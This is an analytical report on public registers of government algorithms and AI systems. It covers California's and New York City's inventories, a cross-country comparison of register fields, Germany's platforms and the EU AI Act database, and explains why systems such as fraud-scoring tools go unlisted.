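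Six agencies withdrew seven systems after reporting them. California published a reason for each, which US federal agencies often failed to do when they removed uses from their high-impact category. Most of the reasons are convincing. The state science center, for example, had disabled the automated features of its camera system. The health department's funding portal is a harder case, because the agency argued partly that the portal does not use machine learning, statistics, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility. By that reasoning, a rule engine like the Dutch welfare tool Avola could help refuse someone a benefit and stay off the list.

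### Testing one missing system against the law

In late December 2020, California's Employment Development Department paused benefits for 1.1 million people after Thomson Reuters software scored claims for likely fraud. CalMatters reported that about 600,000 of the claims later proved legitimate. The department said in the first survey that it had no high-risk systems, but the second inventory includes its Thomson Reuters fraud tool.

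| Part of the legal test | The fraud tool, as the 2026 inventory describes it |
|---|---|
| Uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI | Compares claims with outside data to analyse identity risk |
| Produces a simplified output | Gives risk scores and sorts claims into high, medium and low risk |
| Assists or replaces an official's discretion | Helps staff decide whether to ask a claimant for more information |
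| Materially affects people | Affects people claiming unemployment insurance |
| Has a legal or similarly significant effect | Supports the decision on whether they are eligible |

The tool seems to meet every part of the test. The department never publicly explained why it left the tool out of the first survey. It would not tell CalMatters whether the tool was still in use, because it feared helping criminals. If the department did not use the tool during the period the survey covered, its survey answer may have been correct.

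The six areas that the law names are examples, because the law introduces them with the word "including". Unemployment insurance is not among them, which the department could also have used as an argument. Benefits are not among them either, but the California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives AI that recommends whether to approve or deny benefits as its first example of a high-risk system. The same page tells agencies to ask their own lawyers for help interpreting the law.

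The law covers software that assists a decision, and a request for documents can delay a payment, as it did for parents in the Netherlands. Both points count against a better argument for leaving the tool out of the inventory, which is that it only prompts such a request and a person reviews its output.

The corrections department had less excuse for reporting no high-risk systems in the first survey. State regulations require it to use COMPAS, which assesses prisoners' needs and helps to place them in rehabilitation programmes, and it had used the software for at least a decade by then.

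### What the new entries reveal, and what is still missing

Once an agency accepts the label, its entry can be informative. The corrections department's California Static Risk Assessment uses age, gender and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release on parole. Scores run from 1 to 5. A prisoner who scores 5 cannot join the state's community reentry programmes and will face "High Control" supervision on parole. According to the entry, the department cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

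The university's entry for Turnitin, which estimates whether a student used AI to write an essay, also acknowledges that outside studies have found false positives, especially in the work of students who are not native English speakers.

Copeland and Glaberson think the inventory should include two more systems. One is an assessment system that they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. The other predicts the "risk" of people on Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for low-income residents. They also object that the state does not verify agencies' answers or penalise wrong ones. The reporting duty expires in 2029, but a bill that passed the state Senate in January 2026 would extend it to 2032, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 719* (2025).

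AB 302 does not apply to cities, so San José's inventory is the city's own initiative. *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency* (Langevin, 2025) mentioned it alongside AB 302 as a sign that the federal inventories were becoming a model for others. LAist reported in June 2026 that San José and San Francisco had released their first AI inventories "in recent months", so San José's project may have been under way for a year or more before the city published a list. An AI inventory includes systems because of the technology they use, while California's includes them because of their effect on people, so a translation app would belong in an inventory like San José's but not in the state's.

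### New York's task force

James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, could not answer constituents' questions about the results city software produced. In August 2017 he introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of software they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history by researchers and advocates, reports that the council dropped this requirement in December and created a task force instead. The law took effect in January 2018 as Local Law 49, and the task force had 18 months to recommend how the city should manage its automated decision systems.

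The law defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that agencies use to make or help make decisions. The task force's report (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019)) calls this definition "difficult to work with". For example, city staff use Microsoft Excel every day to analyse data, and the results help them make decisions. The members also found that it was not always clear what counted as a decision, because one agency action can follow a sequence of smaller choices.

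A year after the mayor set up the task force, its members were still unsure how to define the systems, the Brooklyn Eagle (2019) reported. According to a news article reposted by techyes, city officials told a council hearing in April 2019 that they could not identify a single system for the task force to examine in detail. A week later, the AI Now Institute, a research group whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force, published a chart of systems the city was known to use.

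The task force did not settle on a narrower definition. In November 2019 it recommended that a central office tell agencies which kinds of system to examine first, based on factors such as their use of personal data and their possible effect on someone's liberty or finances.

### Local Law 35 and its 86 tools

The mayor responded with an executive order that created an algorithms officer and required agencies to report their tools. Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed out that the new oversight exempted the police's investigative tools.

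The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined the arrangement in 2023. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that agencies reported 23 tools to the city in 2020, but the city published only 16. The missing tools included some that the probation department had reported, because the city advised the department that it did not need to disclose them. The education department had not reported software that uses AI to create personalised lesson plans. The buildings department said it used no AI itself, but it let facade inspectors use AI and did not know which tools they had. The auditors concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI.

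By then Local Law 35 of 2022 had largely replaced the executive order's reporting rules. Every year, agencies must report each tool's name, purpose, data, use and start date, and whether a vendor was involved, according to the New York City Municipal Library's *Annual Report on Use of Algorithmic Tools*. Under the city technology office's three-part test, a tool must use AI, predictive analytics or a similar method, it must help make decisions about policies or carry them out, and those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests.

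The latest report, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before and 31 in 2022. They come from 19 of the 58 participating agencies, including three from the police department. The other 39 agencies, including the housing authority and the departments of finance, buildings and probation, reported none.

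The entries for the child welfare agency describe its tools in useful detail. One model predicts which children under investigation are most likely to suffer severe harm within two years. The agency uses it to choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for an extra quality review, and does not show the scores to the reviewers or the investigators. Another model helps decide which families to consider for 100 housing vouchers. A third forecasts how many cases each borough will have, so that the agency can assign staff. British departments would not need a record for such a forecast. But the New York form has no field for error rates or appeals.

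The technology office does little to check whether the list is complete. At an October 2024 hearing transcribed by citymeetings.nyc (2024), city official Alex Foard claimed "100% compliance" for four years running. When a council member asked whether the office could verify this, Foard replied that agencies certify their own compliance and the office accepts the certification (citymeetings.nyc). The council member also noted that earlier reports gave both the number of tools agencies had identified and the number they reported. Without both numbers, readers can no longer see a gap like the one between 23 and 16.

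In an August 2026 follow-up, the Comptroller's office found that the city had partly carried out all three of the 2023 recommendations but still had no consensus on what AI is, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city also had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, the Comptroller told City & State (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). The city replied that it had just documented a record number of tools. New laws required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess agencies' tools and take complaints. As of August, the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing further.

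### How wide should the definition be?

The same program can appear on one list but not another. The examples below are hypothetical, and the answers are based on a plain reading of each law.

| Program | New York, 2018 law | New York, 2022 law | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that scores benefit claims for fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule engine that checks eligibility for welfare | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
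| Spreadsheet that ranks families for housing by income and size | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Forecast of each borough's caseload | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Spreadsheet that adds up office costs before a manager sets a budget | Yes | No | No |

The best argument for a narrow definition is that time is limited. If a city had 1,000 spreadsheets that helped people make decisions, and each entry took three working days to write, one official would need about 13 years to finish. Journalists and lawyers would then have to search through entries for office budgets to find one for a fraud model. A short list also lets a government ask harder questions about each system, as California does about research and alternatives.

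The best argument for a broad definition is that the agency that would have to disclose a system is usually the one deciding whether a narrow definition covers it. Each extra condition gives the agency another reason to say no, and outsiders cannot check that answer if they do not know the system exists. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reported that when New York State, as distinct from the city, asked its agencies to report AI that directly affects the public, only 13 of about 100 did so. Simple software can also cause harm. Canada's Chinook is built on Excel, and Dutch officials used ordinary database queries to search for benefit claimants by nationality.

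The broad definition seems better for deciding what an agency must mention, and the narrow one for deciding what it must describe in full. An agency could give one line to each program that scores, ranks or checks people, and add a reason if it thinks the program is not high-risk. California already publishes such reasons for systems that agencies report and then withdraw. If it had asked for them from the start, the corrections department would have had to explain in 2024 why COMPAS did not count as high-risk.

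## What the registers share and where they differ

National registers mostly describe systems in similar ways, but few explain how someone could challenge a system. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries, after reducing the registers' differently worded questions to 23 common fields. Every register had fields for a system's name and the body responsible for it. Only the American inventory covered appeals, and only the American and Dutch registers covered risks.

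### What the forms ask

Das and Guha searched for national lists in June and July 2026, leaving out those of single cities or agencies. They found 17 but could not use three. Australia's is open only to members, and they found no downloadable data behind the search pages for China's and India's. They added two international collections, for a total of 16.

| Field | Lists that include it |
|---|---|
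| Name and responsible body | All 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description and stage of development | 14 |
| Legal basis | 2 (France and the Netherlands) |
| Risks | 2 (the Netherlands and the United States) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France and the United States) |
| Appeals | 1 (the United States) |

The lower counts may be slightly too low. For example, the second tier of a British record covers risks, but the comparison lists no risk field for Britain. Das and Guha may have used a shorter summary of each British record, which would also explain why they found almost no blanks in the British data.

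The similarity of two forms is the number of fields they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one form has ten fields, another has eight and they share six, their similarity is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5. The average across all pairs was 0.53. Forms that governments introduced within two years of each other were only slightly more alike than the rest (0.54 against 0.50), a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is no good evidence that governments are settling on a common form, although a test on 16 registers could miss a modest trend.

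### Four layers of visibility

Das and Guha describe four layers that determine what the public can see. The first is institutional scope, or which bodies and systems the register includes. This layer seems to have excluded Chinook, the Canadian visa tool, probably because the register covers only AI.

The second layer, "schema affordances", is what the form has room for. Canada's border agency listed its name-matching software, but the form had no field for explaining how a traveller could dispute a match. The third layer, "reporting realization", is whether officials answer the questions on the form. In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs left blank the field for the demographic data behind its patient score.

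The last layer, public representation, is the picture that the other three produce. About 91% of the Dutch entries describe systems in operation, while 65.5% of Colombia's describe systems in development. The two registers may have different rules about when to list a system, so these figures don't show that Colombia's government is mostly experimenting.

The layers are useful because each gap needs a different remedy. A government can widen its scope rule, add a question or chase officials for answers. But the layers can be hard to separate in practice. When an American agency decides that a use is not high-impact, the questions about safeguards no longer apply to it, so one classification decision changes both the questions on the form and the answers the agency has to provide.

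The American inventory has the lowest average completion, at 54.9%, but it also has 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other list. Argentina's register has five fields and no blanks. If every field counts equally, an average American entry still has about 11 or 12 fields filled in, more than twice as many as an Argentine one.

Some of the American blanks are also legitimate, since most entries are exempt from the questions about safeguards. If the 54.9% figure counts those fields as blank, agencies could not reach 100% even by answering every required question. But exemptions explain only some of the blanks, because agencies also left many required answers empty.

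### When two lists cover the same country

Das and Guha also tested whether different lists of one country's systems contain the same ones. They mainly compared national lists with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of government technology projects, using only its records that gave AI as the main technology. A program compared titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, and proposed 490 matches between national and international lists. The researchers checked these by hand and accepted 81.

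| Country | National register | Public Sector Tech Watch | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |

In the Dutch comparison, 159 of the 168 records in the European collection had no confirmed counterpart in the national register. The register may still include some of these systems, because the two lists may use different names for the same system, or one may describe a whole project and the other a single component. Das and Guha had no complete list of true matches, so they could not tell how many they had missed.

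The lists also differ in scope. The Dutch register includes simple algorithms that are not AI, and British records need not cover tools that only help staff with internal work. Fewer than half of the European collection's systems were in use, and about 41% were pilots. Overlap was much higher in Norway, at least in one direction. The Norwegian register contained 74% of the collection's Norwegian records, but the collection contained only 27% of the register's.

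The overlap between the British lists does not give a reliable estimate of how many tools the government has. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish from one catch, returning them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. For the British lists, the same formula gives 133 × 135 ÷ 6, or about 3,000 tools. But the formula assumes that both lists are random samples of the same set of tools and that researchers have found every match. If they had missed six matches, the estimate would fall by half.

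The unmatched records are more useful as leads. Dutch officials could ask the organisations behind the 159 records whether each system exists, is in use and belongs in the register. That would be manageable and would resolve some of the uncertainty.

### Germany's two platforms

Germany has no national register, but at least five federal or state initiatives publish information about AI. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* examines the two largest. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities") covers public administration. It started in January 2025 with 46 systems in use. By May 2026 it had 115 in use and another 205 that agencies were planning, developing or retiring. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme, lists 1,305 AI projects, mainly to promote research and industry, so it is not really a government register.

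The three researchers turned a 2025 proposal for a German register into a checklist. The proposal calls for an entry within two weeks of a system's launch, a reminder every four months to update it and a final update within four weeks of the system's retirement. Neither platform publishes any deadline or duty to update. The researchers also could not tell whether the platforms keep earlier versions of their entries. Das and colleagues later cited the study as showing that the platforms don't, which slightly overstates its finding. Either way, readers cannot see how an entry has changed.

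The marketplace has fields for data protection assessments, but they were blank for every system the researchers analysed. It also had no entries from the federal criminal police or the Federal Police. The researchers point to credible reports that law enforcement uses AI, though the report they cite as an example is about a state police force. Police tools would be surprising to find there anyway, because the marketplace exists mainly to help officials find reusable software.

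The checklist is more useful for finding gaps than for ranking them. The researchers acknowledge that it gives a missing logo the same weight as missing results from a fundamental rights assessment.

### The European Union's database

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, covering companies and governments. An annex lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing whether people can get public benefits. A provider, usually the developer, must register such a system before putting it on the market or into service. A public authority that uses the system must also register its use. The database was not yet open when the German researchers checked in February 2026.

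The public will not see all of the EU database. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section, which only the European Commission and certain national authorities can access under *Article 49* of the Act. These entries also omit the description of the system's data and operating logic. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Britain and Canada use software to sort visa applications. If an EU country used high-risk AI to do the same, applicants could not look it up in the database.

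A provider may also decide that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Providers cannot use this exemption for systems that profile people. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, would have stopped requiring providers to register the systems they exempt. Parliament and the Council reinstated the duty, as a law firm's briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains.

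The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), shortened these entries. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider a system low-risk or list the countries where it is available. They must still name the legal exemption they rely on and keep their full assessment in case an authority asks for it. A reader in Spain may therefore learn that a provider has exempted its system, but not why, or whether the system is available there. Agencies in the American inventory can similarly call a use "not high-impact" without explaining why.

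The same law postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The law also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, but not the article on registration, so providers probably have little to register until those rules apply.

The rules generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that introduced a scoring system in 2026 could therefore use it for about four years before the system had to appear in the database.

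Some scoring systems may never appear in the database. The German study notes that the Commission's guidelines list logistic regression, a common statistical method for estimating probabilities, as an example of something that is not AI. Yet a simple model can sort people's cases just as a more complicated one does. This supports the Dutch regulator's argument that the database will not replace national registration.

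### The cases side by side

The registers differ most in what they require agencies to list.

| Register | Duty to report | What belongs on the list | Everyday software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Voluntary, though ministries have agreed to deadlines | High-risk AI and impactful algorithms first | Optional |
| Helsinki | Voluntary | AI services in use, including simple programs | Mostly chatbots |
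| United Kingdom | Government policy, with no penalty | Tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with it directly | Internal uses left out |
| United States | Statute | AI uses, including planned and recently retired ones | One form per agency |
| Canada | A central office compiles the list | AI, including unfinished projects | Low-risk embedded products left out |
| California | Statute | High-risk automated decision systems | Left out |
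| New York City | Local law | Tools that materially affect the public | Mostly left out |

They also depend on different people to keep them accurate.

| Register | Upkeep | Outside checks | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Each body edits its own entries | Auditors, the data protection authority, campaigners | Mainly researchers and the bodies themselves |
| Helsinki | Nine entries after six years | Academic critics | Little evidence |
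| United Kingdom | Departments should mark tools as retired | MPs, a legal charity, independent researchers | Researchers and campaigners |
| United States | A new file each year, without lasting identifiers | Federal auditors, inspectors general, journalists | Researchers, journalists and advocacy groups |
| Canada | Second version due by the end of 2026 | Academic researchers | Academic researchers |
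| California | Yearly, but the latest report was five months late | Journalists and researchers | Journalists and researchers |
| New York City | Yearly | The State Comptroller | Auditors and council members |

None of these approaches to everyday software would, on its own, reveal that staff had started using an office assistant on people's cases. Canada's exclusion saves the most work but also makes such a change easiest to miss.

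The last two columns often list the same people. Academics and journalists read the registers largely to find out what is wrong with them, so having many known users may be as much a sign of poor entries as of a useful register.

### Weak duties, narrow definitions or poor knowledge

The most obvious explanation for missing entries is that reporting duties are weak. If that were the main cause, registers should grow once reporting becomes compulsory. Britain's register grew from seven records to 136 in the two and a half years after the government announced a duty to report. Some of that growth must reflect wider use of AI, but the register had hardly grown under the earlier voluntary scheme.

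A legal duty to report does not seem to be enough to fill a register. California's statute at first produced an empty list, and only 19 of 58 New York City agencies (33%) reported a tool for 2025 under a local law. By contrast, 195 of 342 Dutch municipalities (57%) had published at least one entry voluntarily by June 2026. The comparison with New York favors the Dutch, because every municipality handles a wide range of public services, while a New York agency may have a single job and no tools to report.

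Narrow definitions explain some of the differences between lists, including Chinook's absence from Canada's. They explain California's empty list less convincingly, because agencies reported six systems in the next inventory under the same definition. How agencies interpret a definition also matters, as NASA showed when it began listing research and development.

Agencies sometimes do not know what they run. In some American cities, IT departments found AI tools only after other staff had bought them. This explains fairly well why office software is missing from a register, but it is a poor excuse for omitting a risk score that an agency uses routinely, such as COMPAS in California's prisons. Nor does it explain why New York City left probation tools off its published list after the department had reported them.

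All three explanations therefore have some support, each for a different kind of gap. A duty gets more agencies to take part, a broad definition gives them fewer reasons to omit a system, and better internal records help them find the software they bought casually. But a stronger duty alone would not be enough, because in most of these cases the agency that runs the software also decides whether the rule covers it, and nobody routinely checks that decision.

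### Starting from somewhere else

Outsiders can build a list without waiting for agencies to report. Das and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 157 AI uses at 64 of 142 American federal agencies, before the first order requiring inventories. Rotterdam's auditors, Britain's Public Law Project and the Canadian researcher Joanna Redden also made their own counts or lists. This work takes skill, and an outside list goes out of date unless someone pays to maintain it. Auditors have an advantage over charities and academics because they can usually demand documents.

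Freedom of information requests work best when somebody already knows what to ask for. They helped expose the pattern among the highest scores in the Dutch childcare model, but journalists and politicians already suspected discrimination by then. They are less useful for discovering unknown systems. The request for the data behind California's empty inventory showed how little the state had collected, but it could not produce information that no one had written down.

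Agencies create purchasing records to pay suppliers, so the records exist whatever an agency thinks of registers. An auditor could search them for companies known to sell fraud scores or case-sorting tools, then ask each buyer what it does with the software. But a contract does not show whether or how an agency uses the product, as California's chief technology officer has pointed out.

Purchasing records would also miss software that agencies build themselves. In the 2025 American inventory, agencies reported that 34.1% of uses were developed in-house, 37.3% by contractors and 26.1% by both. Even a perfect search of contracts would therefore find only about 63% of those uses. It would probably have missed the Dutch childcare model, which the benefits agency's own staff built. Free tools would be hard to find too, as would features that a supplier adds to an existing product.

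Other agency paperwork could fill some of these gaps. Das and colleagues describe how Emma Lurie and others compared the American inventory with two kinds of federal document. One is the notice an agency publishes when it keeps records that staff can look up by a person's name or number. The other is the request for approval an agency makes before collecting information from the public. A system that scores benefit claimants might appear in either, even if the agency never listed it as AI. But Lurie and colleagues found systems difficult to follow across the three sources, because the sources lack shared identifiers and describe systems at different levels of detail.

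Security approvals are another possibility, because American federal information systems need one before they operate. But an approval can cover a large system without mentioning the AI inside it. Agencies also seem unsure how to report these approvals. The Interior Department's 2024 inventory listed 52 uses as having an approval, and its next inventory listed the same uses as having none, so an auditor would need to see the actual approvals.

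Registers list software, while notices to the people affected start from a particular decision. Notices could therefore be most useful for telling people what happened in their own case, which registers have done least to explain. Canada's notes on visa refusals are an early example, although the first ones reportedly did not mention the software. The Dutch government is still studying what decision letters should say about algorithms. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make a decision about them, but the Digital Omnibus postponed that duty to December 2027 along with the other rules.

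A notice is also limited, because it cannot show whether software selects one group more often than another, and an official may not know enough to write it. Canadian visa officers, for example, do not directly see the output of the tool that identifies applications for extra checks, so the department's computer system would have to record the tool's involvement and add it to the letter automatically.

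Such a letter could also give the system's entry number in the public register. An applicant could then look up what the tool does, and a lawyer with twenty refusals could see whether the same tool had handled all of them. If a letter named a tool with no entry, the applicant would discover a gap in the register without searching for one.
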